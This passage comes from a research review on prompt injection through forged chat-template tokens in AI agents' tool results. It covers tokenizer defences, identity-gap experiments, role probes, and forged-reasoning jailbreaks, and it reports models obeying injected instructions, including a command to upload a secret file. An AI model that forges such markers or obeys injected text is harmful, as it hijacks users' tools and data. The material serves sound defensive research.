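| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 |

The last row covers OpenAI's open models, which use the company's harmony format. The zero in this row means the option would split every marker in the Hugging Face version of their tokenizer, but a server running these models may not have turned the option on.

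The audit measures what the option would do if a server used it, but most servers apparently don't. With default settings, both kinds of marker get through, so the distinction between the two declarations makes no difference. It matters to a developer who has enabled the recommended option for tool results and assumed that this solved the problem of forged markers.

### Two repairs that fail silently

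According to Zhan and colleagues, two repairs can fail without warning, and enabling the option is the first. The tokenizer raises no error when it leaves a `special:false` token whole. A developer who tests the repair with a role marker will see it correctly split into ordinary tokens, and may never test a marker for tool results.

The second repair is to call the tokenizer's inner model directly, which skips the search for added tokens. In most current tokenizers, this model uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces according to a learned list of merges. The inner model has no list of added tokens, so it splits markers of both kinds.

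However, calling the BPE model directly also skips the normalizer and the pre-tokenizer. Besides finding words, the pre-tokenizer rewrites each byte of the text as a printable symbol. The BPE vocabulary consists of those symbols, so raw text that skips this step may not match anything. Zhan and colleagues found that the shortcut dropped spaces at the start of the text, lost accents stored as separate characters, and returned no tokens for an emoji.

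Markers consist of plain ASCII characters, which the shortcut handles correctly, so a developer who tests it only on markers will conclude that it works. But it corrupts some ordinary text. A customer's accented name would reach the model misspelled, and a reply consisting of a single emoji would arrive empty. A useful test must include role markers, tool markers, and ordinary text with leading spaces, accents and emoji.

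### The source-aware encoder

Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that avoids both failures by tokenizing trusted and untrusted spans of the prompt separately. Trusted spans, which come from the template, go through the normal tokenizer. Untrusted spans go through a copy that differs only in that it doesn't search for added tokens. The copy keeps the pre-tokenizer and BPE merges, so its output decodes to exactly the original bytes, including accents and emoji. It also splits `special:false` tokens. The encoder requires no training or other change to the model.

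For most models, removing the search guarantees that untrusted text cannot produce a reserved id, because BPE can output only ids from the base vocabulary and developers usually give added tokens higher ids. Kimi-K2 is an exception because its five tool-protocol tokens have ids inside the base vocabulary, so BPE might produce them by merging.

A constrained version of the encoder handles such cases. A text of *n* bytes has positions numbered from 0, before the first byte, to *n*, after the last. An arrow runs from position *i* to position *j* whenever the bytes between them match a vocabulary entry, so every tokenization of the text is a path from 0 to *n*. The encoder deletes all arrows that belong to reserved ids and takes a shortest remaining path, which is a tokenization with the fewest tokens possible without those ids. Some path always remains, because the vocabulary has an entry for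 each of the 256 possible bytes.

On Kimi-K2, this version excluded all five ids and reproduced the text exactly. But it might split some harmless text in unusual ways, because the shortest path is not always the one BPE would choose.

Either version requires the server to identify which spans are untrusted. Tool results are easy to identify because the message list has a field for them. A retrieved document is harder to identify if an application pastes it into the same message as the developer's instructions. The boundary is then lost before the server receives the message, so the server has to treat the whole message as trusted or untrusted unless the application marks the document separately.

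### The cost on harmless tasks

A defence that changes the model's input could make an agent worse at its normal work. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two ways, the first of which didn't involve running a model. They compared the token ids that the standard tokenizer and the source-aware encoder produced for harmless tool results, using 545 results from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments and 17 from InjecAgent. The ids were identical for all of these results with the tokenizers of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 and GLM-4.5. This is expected, because removing the search for markers doesn't change how text without markers is encoded.

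Second, they ran agents on the 57 user tasks from the same three AgentDojo environments, with no attacks, three times with the encoder and three times without. The agents completed 69.0% of tasks with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The completion rate with the encoder was 7.0 percentage points higher in one run, 3.5 points lower in another and 8.8 points higher in the third. None of these differences was statistically significant.

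The apparent improvement is almost certainly noise. If the encoder leaves harmless tool results unchanged, the agents had nearly the same input in both conditions, and vLLM's output can vary between runs even at settings that should make it repeatable. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13.6 points or more, so it could have missed a moderate loss. The comparison of ids is much stronger evidence that the encoder is harmless on ordinary traffic.

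Neither test covers text that quotes a marker, the only harmless text that the encoder changes. None of the 562 tool results can have contained a marker, because no token differed in any of them. A model that reads a tutorial on chat templates through this encoder receives every character, but each marker is split into several tokens. It is not yet known whether this affects the model's answers about the tutorial. A coding agent that works on chat software would be a good test case.

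## How much of an attack comes from the special token itself

A server that re-encodes a forged marker removes its special token but leaves its characters in the prompt. This helps to the extent that the attack relied on the token rather than the characters.

Most experiments on template-token forgery can't separate the effect of the special tokens from the effect of the text that comes with them. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) put the same injected instruction into InjecAgent's tool results with and without the target model's chat template. Adding the template raised the attack success rate from 0% to 57% on GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% on xAI's Grok-2. However, the template added text as well as tokens, and the models ran on hosted services, where the researchers couldn't observe how the forged markers were encoded.

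The main experiment in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* avoids both problems. Zhan and colleagues ran open models on their own servers and supplied the token ids directly, so they could change an attack's encoding while keeping every character the same. This requires control of the tokenizer, which limits the findings to open-weight models.

### Four versions of one attack

Zhan and colleagues drew 400 cases from each of InjecAgent's two attack types, direct harm and data stealing. In each case, the model receives a tool result that contains a forged block with four markers from the model's chat template. The block appears to end the tool result, add a system message with the attacker's instruction, and start a new user message. Within a model family, only the instruction changes from case to case.

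An attack succeeds if the model's next output includes a call to the attacker's tool. For data stealing, this criterion is more lenient than the original benchmark, which also requires the agent to send the data to the attacker.

The experiment has four main conditions.

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Special tokens | Normal encoding |
| Split | Ordinary tokens | Normal encoding |
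| Matched | Special tokens | Some ordinary words cut into extra pieces |
| Plaintext | None, only plain labels such as "System:" | Normal encoding |

Reserved, Split and Matched contain exactly the same characters. A model receives Reserved from a server with default settings and Split from a server that re-encodes forged markers.

### Controlling for the extra tokens

The Reserved and Split prompts also differ in length. Splitting the four markers adds 31 to 33 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B and 7 or 8 on GLM-4.5, so a lower success rate under Split could come from the longer, differently divided prompt.

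A tokenizer normally divides a given text in one way, but its vocabulary allows others. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes the word "tokenization" as "token" and "ization", although "token", "iza" and "tion" would spell the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that unusual divisions like this can get a request past a model's safety training without changing the request's text.

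The Matched condition controls for prompt length. It keeps the forged markers as special tokens and breaks ordinary words at the start of the tool result into smaller tokens until the prompt has as many tokens as the Split version of the same case. Matched and Split then have the same characters and the same number of tokens, but differ in whether the markers are special tokens.

Split and Matched also differ in where the unusual divisions fall. Split uses the tokenizer's standard encoding of the marker's characters, whereas Matched contains word pieces that the tokenizer would never produce. If those pieces make the attacker's instruction harder to follow, they should lower the success rate under Matched and make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it is.

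Models usually still perform well on such text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks with randomly divided text. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Matched is a much milder change because it affects only a few words of the prompt.

Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as the difference between the two attack success rates (ASR):

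identity gap = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

A gap of zero would mean that special tokens give the attacker no advantage over the same characters encoded as ordinary tokens. A separate comparison of Reserved with Matched measures the effect of the extra tokens.

### A worked example

On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases (about 393 of 400) under Reserved and 97.8% under Matched. The extra tokens therefore barely reduced the attack's success rate.

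Under Split, the success rate was 39.7%. The identity gap, 97.8% minus 39.7%, is 58.2 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates. In more than half of cases, the attack depended on the markers being special tokens.

The rate under Plaintext was 51.6%, so the split template did about 12 points worse than plain labels. On this model, the forged template's whole advantage over plain labels came from its special tokens.

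### Results on four model families

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The rates below are averages over three to five runs.

| Model | Attack type | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
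| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

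The gap is between 39 and 66 points on three of the four families. Reserved and Matched never differ by more than 1.7 points, so prompt length doesn't explain the gap. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because serving settings differed between families. For example, GLM-4.5 ran at lower numerical precision.

Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its gap was 8.1 points for direct harm and indistinguishable from zero for data stealing. The forged template still worked on this model, but most of the attack's strength came from the markers' characters, since the split template beat plain labels by 55 points for direct harm and 48 for data stealing.

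A small change to those characters supports this. Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which left its length and token count the same. The attack's success rate fell 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points on every other model they tested. Those models included Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, where the identity gap for direct harm was 18.0 points.

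A remaining objection is that Split disturbs the text at the marker, while Matched disturbs it about 25 tokens earlier. To address this, Zhan and colleagues also put the extra tokens in the ordinary text immediately before or after a marker. Placing them before it changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Placing them after it lowered the gap by more than 3 points only on Llama-3.1-8B, where the direct-harm gap fell from 58 to 44. Disruption next to the marker may therefore explain part of Llama's gap, but not most of it.

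The gap also remains under a stricter definition of success, which requires the model to supply every argument the attacker's tool needs. This lowered the direct-harm gap from 58.2 to 51.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B and made almost no difference on the other models. InjecAgent is well suited to this check because its instructions include the details the tools need. About 30% of the instructions GPT-4 generated for the benchmark lacked such details, so Qiusi Zhan and colleagues added them by hand.

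### Complete tasks and tool markers

Zhan and colleagues used 409 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo to test whether the gap also appears in complete tasks. The identity gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

These averages combine very different environments. On Qwen3-8B, the gap was 27.4 points in the travel environment but only 2.2 in banking. On Qwen3-32B, it was 0.5 points in the office workspace, where the attack rarely worked even without a defense, so re-encoding could not lower its success rate by much.

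A second set of 224 pairs covered three environments and added two models. Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhan and colleagues tested only on banking, had an attack success rate of 19.1% under Matched and 6.7% under Split. The 12.4-point gap is much smaller than on InjecAgent, but it is still about two-thirds of the Matched rate. The agent completed 24.0% of its users' tasks under Split and 26.6% under Reserved, so the lower attack success rate under Split wasn't due to the agent breaking down. Attacks succeeded more often under Matched than under Split in all ten combinations of model and environment.

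The main experiments use role markers, but Zhan and colleagues also built a forged block entirely from tool-protocol tokens that the standard tokenizer option misses. This block appears to end the current tool result and begin a second one. Llama-3.1-8B has no tokens of this kind, but all the other models showed a gap for direct harm.

| Model | Identity gap, tool markers (points) | Identity gap, role markers (points) |
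|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 9.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.9 | 17.7 |

When both attacks used special tokens, a fake tool result had a success rate 18 to 51 percentage points lower than a fake system message. A server that relies on the standard option would leave attackers with the advantage of the fake system message.

### What the model learns about a marker

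Because a model receives text only as vectors, a special token's id should matter only because it determines which learned vector the model receives.

Zhan and colleagues tested this by replacing only the vectors at the forged markers' positions in the Reserved prompt, which kept the prompt's length the same. They ran all 510 of InjecAgent's direct-harm cases on two models.

| Vector at each marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
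|---|---|---|
| The marker's own vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another special token's vector | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's vector | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary spelling | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| No replacement, markers split into ordinary tokens | 39.8% | 78.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack worked almost as well with the vector of an unrelated special token, which normally marks calls to built-in tools. A single ordinary token with a similar vector worked just as well, so the attack doesn't depend on the exact vector of a message marker. On Qwen3-8B, another special token's vector also preserved the attack, while the vectors of ordinary tokens reduced its success by 6 or 7 points. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker because the special tokens contributed little to the attack on that model.

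The average vector is a useful comparison because some developers start training from it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes adding markers for chat messages, reasoning and tool calls. Random starting vectors made training of the larger model unstable, so the developers started each marker's vector at the average for its ordinary spelling and then trained it. An average vector is thus roughly what a marker would have before a model learned the marker's function. With this vector, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell 40 points short of its full strength.

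These swaps change the model's internal input, which an attacker who can only write text can't do directly. But such an attacker can put ordinary tokens in a web page and try other spellings, so the result with the similar ordinary token is a warning for defenders.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers train a base model to continue text, then use instruction tuning to teach it to hold conversations. If models learn to rely on special tokens during instruction tuning, base models should show less preference for those tokens than instruction-tuned models do.

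Base models don't end their turn, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't score complete outputs. They supplied the beginning of a tool call and compared the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, for continuing with the attacker's tool or the user's tool. The identity gap in this test is the lead of the attacker's tool under Matched minus its lead under Split.

| Model | Gap in the base version (logits) | Gap after instruction tuning (logits) |
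|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

The gap rose in all three pairs, and none of the base models clearly favoured the special tokens. This is good evidence that instruction tuning strengthens the preference, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Seed-OSS-36B has a smaller gap than Qwen3-8B in this test but a much larger one in actual attacks. This may be because every model received the start of a tool call in Qwen3's format, which Seed-OSS-36B doesn't use.

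Zhan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the conversations used for instruction tuning, where special tokens appear only where a message really begins or ends. Their vectors therefore become a reliable signal that a new message has started, and a forged special token produces the same signal. Ordinary tokens don't produce it, so the model has to infer from the text that a new message has started.

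### What happens without reasoning

Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, which may be how it recognises a split marker as the start of a message. To test this, Zhan and colleagues turned the reasoning off in every condition.

For direct harm, the identity gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Forgery with special tokens succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate under Split fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. Most of the new failures were outputs with no tool call. For data stealing, the gap grew from almost zero to about 26 points.

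The gap on Qwen3-8B is therefore small only when the model uses reasoning, because it then usually responds to the characters alone as it would to the special tokens, which helps the attacker. Without reasoning, it responds to special tokens much as the other families do.

The effect was smaller on Qwen3-32B, where the gap grew from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points, but the split attack's success rate there was already about 12%, so it could not fall much further. Turning reasoning off also changes how a model handles tasks in general. The experiment shows that the effect of split markers depends on reasoning in Qwen3, but not which reasoning step matters.

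### A study that found no effect

An earlier experiment seemed to show that special tokens hardly matter. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented Phantom, a system that automatically searches for effective forged templates. On AgentDojo, its templates had an average success rate of 79.8% across eight models, seven of them closed commercial ones, compared with 39.9% for the benchmark's "important message".

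To find out why the templates worked, Deng and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B. They selected cases in which a forged template succeeded and a plain injection failed, then changed the template and measured the probability of the tool call the attacker wanted.

| Change to the template | Probability of the attacker's tool call |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00% |
| Markers split into single characters | 99.99% |
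| Angle brackets written as HTML codes | 46.29% |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

Splitting the markers left the text unchanged and had almost no effect on the attack, while removing the brackets nearly eliminated it. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags, and that models have learned a general tendency to treat such text as structure. If so, re-encoding would be almost useless as a defence.

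Zhan and colleagues also split markers into single characters in their own cases and found a gap of 54.2 points on Qwen3-8B, again compared with a version that had special tokens and the same total number of tokens. The gap for standard re-encoding was much smaller, at 8.1 points, so splitting a marker into single characters hurt the attacker more on this model.

They attribute the disagreement to the measurement. They selected cases as Deng and colleagues did, supplied the beginning of a tool call, and calculated the probability that the model would choose the attacker's tool from those available. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered this probability from 99.998% to 99.860%, which closely matches the earlier result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

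Near 100%, a large change in the model's preference for the attacker's tool barely changes the probability. The odds of the model choosing that tool fall from about 50,000 to 1 at 99.998% to about 700 to 1 at 99.860%, yet both probabilities round to 100%. The measurement also starts after the tool call has begun, whereas in a real run an attack can fail earlier, when the model decides whether to call a tool.

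The two teams may not have measured exactly the same quantity. Deng and colleagues describe theirs once as the probability of the token that starts a tool call and elsewhere as the probability of the target call. A ceiling effect is likely under either definition, since their starting value was 100.00%. Case selection doesn't explain the disagreement, because the same selection raised the identity gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

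Deng and colleagues were partly right, because Qwen3-8B does respond strongly to the appearance of a marker, as the test with capital letters also showed. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test Phantom's own templates, which may depend less on special tokens than a single handwritten block does. But a probability so close to 100% can't establish that splitting has no effect on complete attacks, and the Llama result shows that the conclusion doesn't extend to other models.

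### How the gap changes with the attack

Zhan and colleagues used one forged block per model family for nearly all their results. As a check, they wrote two more blocks and tested them with two models on every direct-harm case. One adds a fake assistant reply, followed by a user message with the attacker's instruction. The other puts the instruction in a system message and then begins a reply in which the assistant agrees.

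| Forged block | Identity gap, Llama-3.1-8B (points) | Identity gap, Qwen3-8B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.2 | 5.5 |
| Assistant reply, then user message | 54.6 | −0.3 |
| System message, then assistant's agreement | 61.5 | 18.8 |

The choice of block made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Qwen3-8B it determined whether the success rate depended on which tokens the markers became. With the fake reply and user message, the attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded about 94% of the time regardless of the tokens. A single figure for Qwen3-8B therefore applies only to the attack tested and doesn't show how much the model relies on special tokens in general.

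The role named in the forged message can also affect the gap. Replacing "system" with "user" changed the gap by less than 3 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but on GLM-4.5 it reduced the direct-harm gap from 59.0 to 34.1. On GLM-4.5, a split user marker was a much more effective attack than a split system marker.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, independently compared special and ordinary tokens while keeping the text the same. They gave five open models 296 simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and added an instruction to output a particular code. The instruction was in the user's message instead of a tool result. They didn't control for the number of tokens, although results from Zhan and colleagues suggest that this usually has little effect.

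With no markers, the instruction succeeded in 62.4% of cases on average. A forged user message raised this to 92.8% when its markers were written in ordinary tokens and 99.9% when they were written in special tokens. The markers' appearance therefore added 30.4 points, and the special tokens added only 7.1 more. On Llama-3.1-8B, the special tokens added just 0.3 points because the attack already succeeded 99.7% of the time without them.

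Yang and colleagues then told the models in the system message to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it.

| Model | Ordinary tokens, no warning | Special tokens, no warning | Ordinary tokens, with warning | Special tokens, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 67.2% | 100.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0% | 100.0% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
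| Gemma-4-31B | 99.0% | 99.7% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates of the two forms of the attack differed by 48 points when the warning was present. Without the warning, both forms succeeded almost every time, which hid the difference. The warning applied only to the user's message, and the model apparently treated the special tokens as the end of that message. On Gemma-4-31B, the warning stopped nearly all attacks in either form, and on gpt-oss-20b it stopped almost none.

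A forged tool result also depended heavily on special tokens. Without the warning, its success rate on Qwen3.8-27B was 66.2% with special tokens and 14.5% with ordinary ones.

A forged system message gave the opposite result. Across the five models, it succeeded in 46.9% of cases with special tokens and 68.0% with ordinary ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%, so re-encoding the special tokens as ordinary ones would have helped the attacker. Yang and colleagues point out that the re-encoded text stays inside the user's message, which the model is already answering.

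Zhan and colleagues also used a forged system message on Llama-3.1-8B, but re-encoding cut their success rate from 98.2% to 39.7%. They put the message in a tool result and requested a tool call, while Yang and colleagues put theirs in a user message and requested a short code. Neither group tested which of these differences reversed the effect.

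## Why imitated markers work without special tokens

Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that forged markers often work even as ordinary tokens, so the models must be responding to something in the text other than special tokens.

### Two cues and a reliable rule

Edelman and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of cue: a message's content (its meaning and style) and its structure (the markers and formatting around it). In ordinary conversations, both point to the right speaker.

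The reliable rule is to read the role name after the most recent special token. A looser version accepts any string that looks like a marker. To show how similar the two versions are, Edelman and colleagues designed a small two-layer network that can follow either. The first layer identifies role names that come right after a marker, and the second finds the latest of them. A setting controls how much a fake marker counts, from 0, where the network ignores it, to 1, where it counts as much as a real one.

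If a conversation has no fake markers, this setting doesn't affect what the network computes, so training on such conversations doesn't favor the reliable rule. The same network can also ignore markers and rely on content alone. All three rules work on ordinary conversations and differ only under attack.

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Another role's style, no fake markers | Fake markers, true role's style | Fake markers and matching style |
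|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accept any marker, real or fake | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accept only special tokens | Right | Right | Right | Right |

This is a mathematical illustration, and the entries for the content rule hold only with high probability. Edelman and colleagues don't prove that real models learn any of these rules in training.

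### Comparing an injection with a real request

An injection can fail because the model identifies it as third-party text, or because the model would refuse the request no matter who made it. For example, one AgentDojo task is to send a security code from the user's email to someone else and then delete the sent message. A model may refuse this task without identifying the request as third-party text.

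To separate the two explanations, Edelman and colleagues measured how often a model carried out the attacker's task when the real user requested it. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace. In the control condition, the agent finished the user's task, and the user then asked for the attacker's task in a new message. In the injection condition, that request was inside a tool result, in a forged block that imitated the agent's answer and a new user message. The last column gives the rate in the injection condition divided by the rate in the control condition.

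| Model | Obeyed the user | Obeyed the injection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

GPT-5.4 carried out requests from the forged user almost as often as the same requests from the real user. Its attack success rate was 47.8%, but it also failed to carry out half of these requests when they came from the real user, so the failed attacks don't show that it resisted them.

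The ratio can exceed 100% because the two rates come from separate runs, and the injection rate can be the higher one. A ratio above 100% could mean that a model obeys injections more readily than its user, but it could also be chance. For Claude Opus 5, the rates differ by only 1.1 points and a ratio of 100% is within the margin of error, so Edelman and colleagues doubt that it prefers injections. The two conditions also differ in timing, since the real request comes after the first task is finished and the injected one comes in the middle of it.

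The ratio measures a model's confusion about who is speaking, while the plain success rate is closer to a measure of the damage an attacker could do. Claude Opus 5 has the highest ratio in the table, but the attack succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 5, which accepts more of these requests from anyone.

### What the test assumes about escaping

These results depend on the permissive assumption that the attacker's text enters the tool result exactly as written. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters, so a forged block may lose the line breaks that make it look like a new message. Edelman and colleagues turned this off to test the models rather than the tool formats. They argue that the assumption is fair because a model could still use the special tokens to find the true message boundaries.

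They also state that forged markers reached the models only as ordinary tokens. This claim is easy to verify for an open model, but outsiders can't see how the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini encode tool results.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the test on two models with escaping turned on. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. They also switched the tool results to JSON and escaped quotation marks and line breaks. The ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Claude Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps less than one might expect, although the application's developer, not the attacker, chooses the data format.

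A simpler set of 24 tasks mostly avoids the problem of refusals. Each task can be either the user's request or the attacker's, and every correct outcome requires a tool call, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing. The injection succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and in more than 98% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model's resistance in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model on these tasks, obeying 72.5% of the injections, but it had shown almost no resistance in AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio in AgentDojo but obeyed every injection here.

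### The "Who said what" test

The injections in these experiments combined fake markers with text that sounded like a user, so they can't show which cue misled the models. To separate the cues, Edelman and colleagues gave the model a prewritten conversation, picked a short snippet that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing that snippet was a tool result. They then compared the model's logits for "Yes" and "No".

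One version of the test has misleading content. It merges the text of several consecutive messages from an agent's conversation into a single message, without any markers in between. A snippet from the middle may sound like a user even though it is part of a tool result. The other version has fake structure. Its messages contain random web text, so their style doesn't indicate the speaker, and fake markers and role names surround some of that text.

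The models were vulnerable to different attacks. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never failed on misleading content but did fail on fake structure, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. In a related test based on the researchers' own agent tasks, Qwen3.5-27B answered every question correctly for ordinary conversations and incorrectly for both kinds of attack.

The comparison between the two cues is rough. Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of fake structure marker on each model and reported the most effective one, which makes structure look stronger than an average across styles would. The results also changed with the wording of the question. The researchers don't claim that any model relies on a fixed mixture of cues, and a model may well use different ones in different contexts.

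### Style against markers

Ye and colleagues studied the same confusion in models' activations, the values a model computes internally for each token. They trained role probes, simple classifiers that use a token's activations to estimate which role's markers surround it.

A probe trained on real conversations would learn that questions come from users and that rambling analysis is the model's reasoning. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took neutral passages from the web and placed each one inside the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the same passages appeared in every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The probability it assigns to the user role is called "Userness", and the other roles have corresponding scores.

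The first test of the probes used a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%. The score was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation inside a single user message, where the same text had a Userness of only 2%. The scores barely changed, so the probes were responding to style even though they were trained to detect the effect of markers.

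They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside tool markers, which is the situation in an indirect prompt injection.

| Model | Userness with user markers | Userness with tool markers | Tool score with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

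If markers decided the matter, Userness would fall to nearly zero in the third column. It fell by only 3 to 12 points.

#### Effects on behaviour

Ye and colleagues first used jailbreaks to test whether probe scores are related to what the model does. They added forged reasoning to harmful requests in a user message, imitating the models' clipped reasoning style. The forgeries succeeded 61% of the time on average, but only 10% of the time after another model rewrote them in normal prose with the same argument. On gpt-oss-20b, the rewrite lowered the average reasoning score of the forged text from 79% to 29%. Replacing only the phrase "The user", which is common in that model's reasoning, lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

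The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time when it gave an absurd reason for allowing the request, such as the user wearing a green shirt, and 63% of the time when the reason was plausible. This is strong evidence that the attack doesn't work by persuasion, since a bad argument should persuade less often than a good one. In a later account of the work, Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to treat text that resembles reasoning as suspect, including their own reasoning, but still can't identify roles correctly.

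A second experiment used a web page with a hidden command to upload a secret file. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different frames. Some frames explicitly attributed the text to a user, some used message headers copied from other models' chat templates, and others gave no source. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after statistical adjustment for the role named in the frame.

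This experiment supports a broader conclusion than the one about style, because the command's wording stayed the same and the differences in Userness came from the text around it, which Edelman and colleagues would call structure. The frame with the highest Userness copied ChatML's header for a user message. gpt-oss-20b uses a different format, so it almost certainly received that header as ordinary tokens.

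### Position and labels

Attackers can also benefit from where their text appears. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same name. They kept the wording fixed and changed the instruction's position, its message role, and a text label naming its source. The study has no attacker and no forged markers, so it shows how models handle non-adversarial conflicts.

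When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, 23% to 63% did. The Qwen3 models usually followed the later message when the conflicting lines came from the user, a tool result or a saved note. This helps an attacker, because an agent normally reads a tool result after its user's request.

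A label in ordinary text could be more effective than the real role. Laddha and colleagues put an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, either in the system message or in a user message that labeled it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 points. However, chat templates also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the policy's position relative to those descriptions differed between the two versions. The system message did not have this disadvantage in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

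The results also differed by model family. Qwen3 followed a policy at the start of the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which received the policy in a developer message, followed it in 63% and 76% of conflicts. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88% of the time in a developer message but only 54% to 63% of the time as labelled text in a user message. These models clearly use the real role, at least in some positions.

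The probes suggest a weaker role for markers on gpt-oss-20b. When Ye and colleagues inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens into a scrambled conversation, it received a system score of about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns system messages and the other developer messages, but they are a reason not to treat a probe score as a complete account of behaviour.

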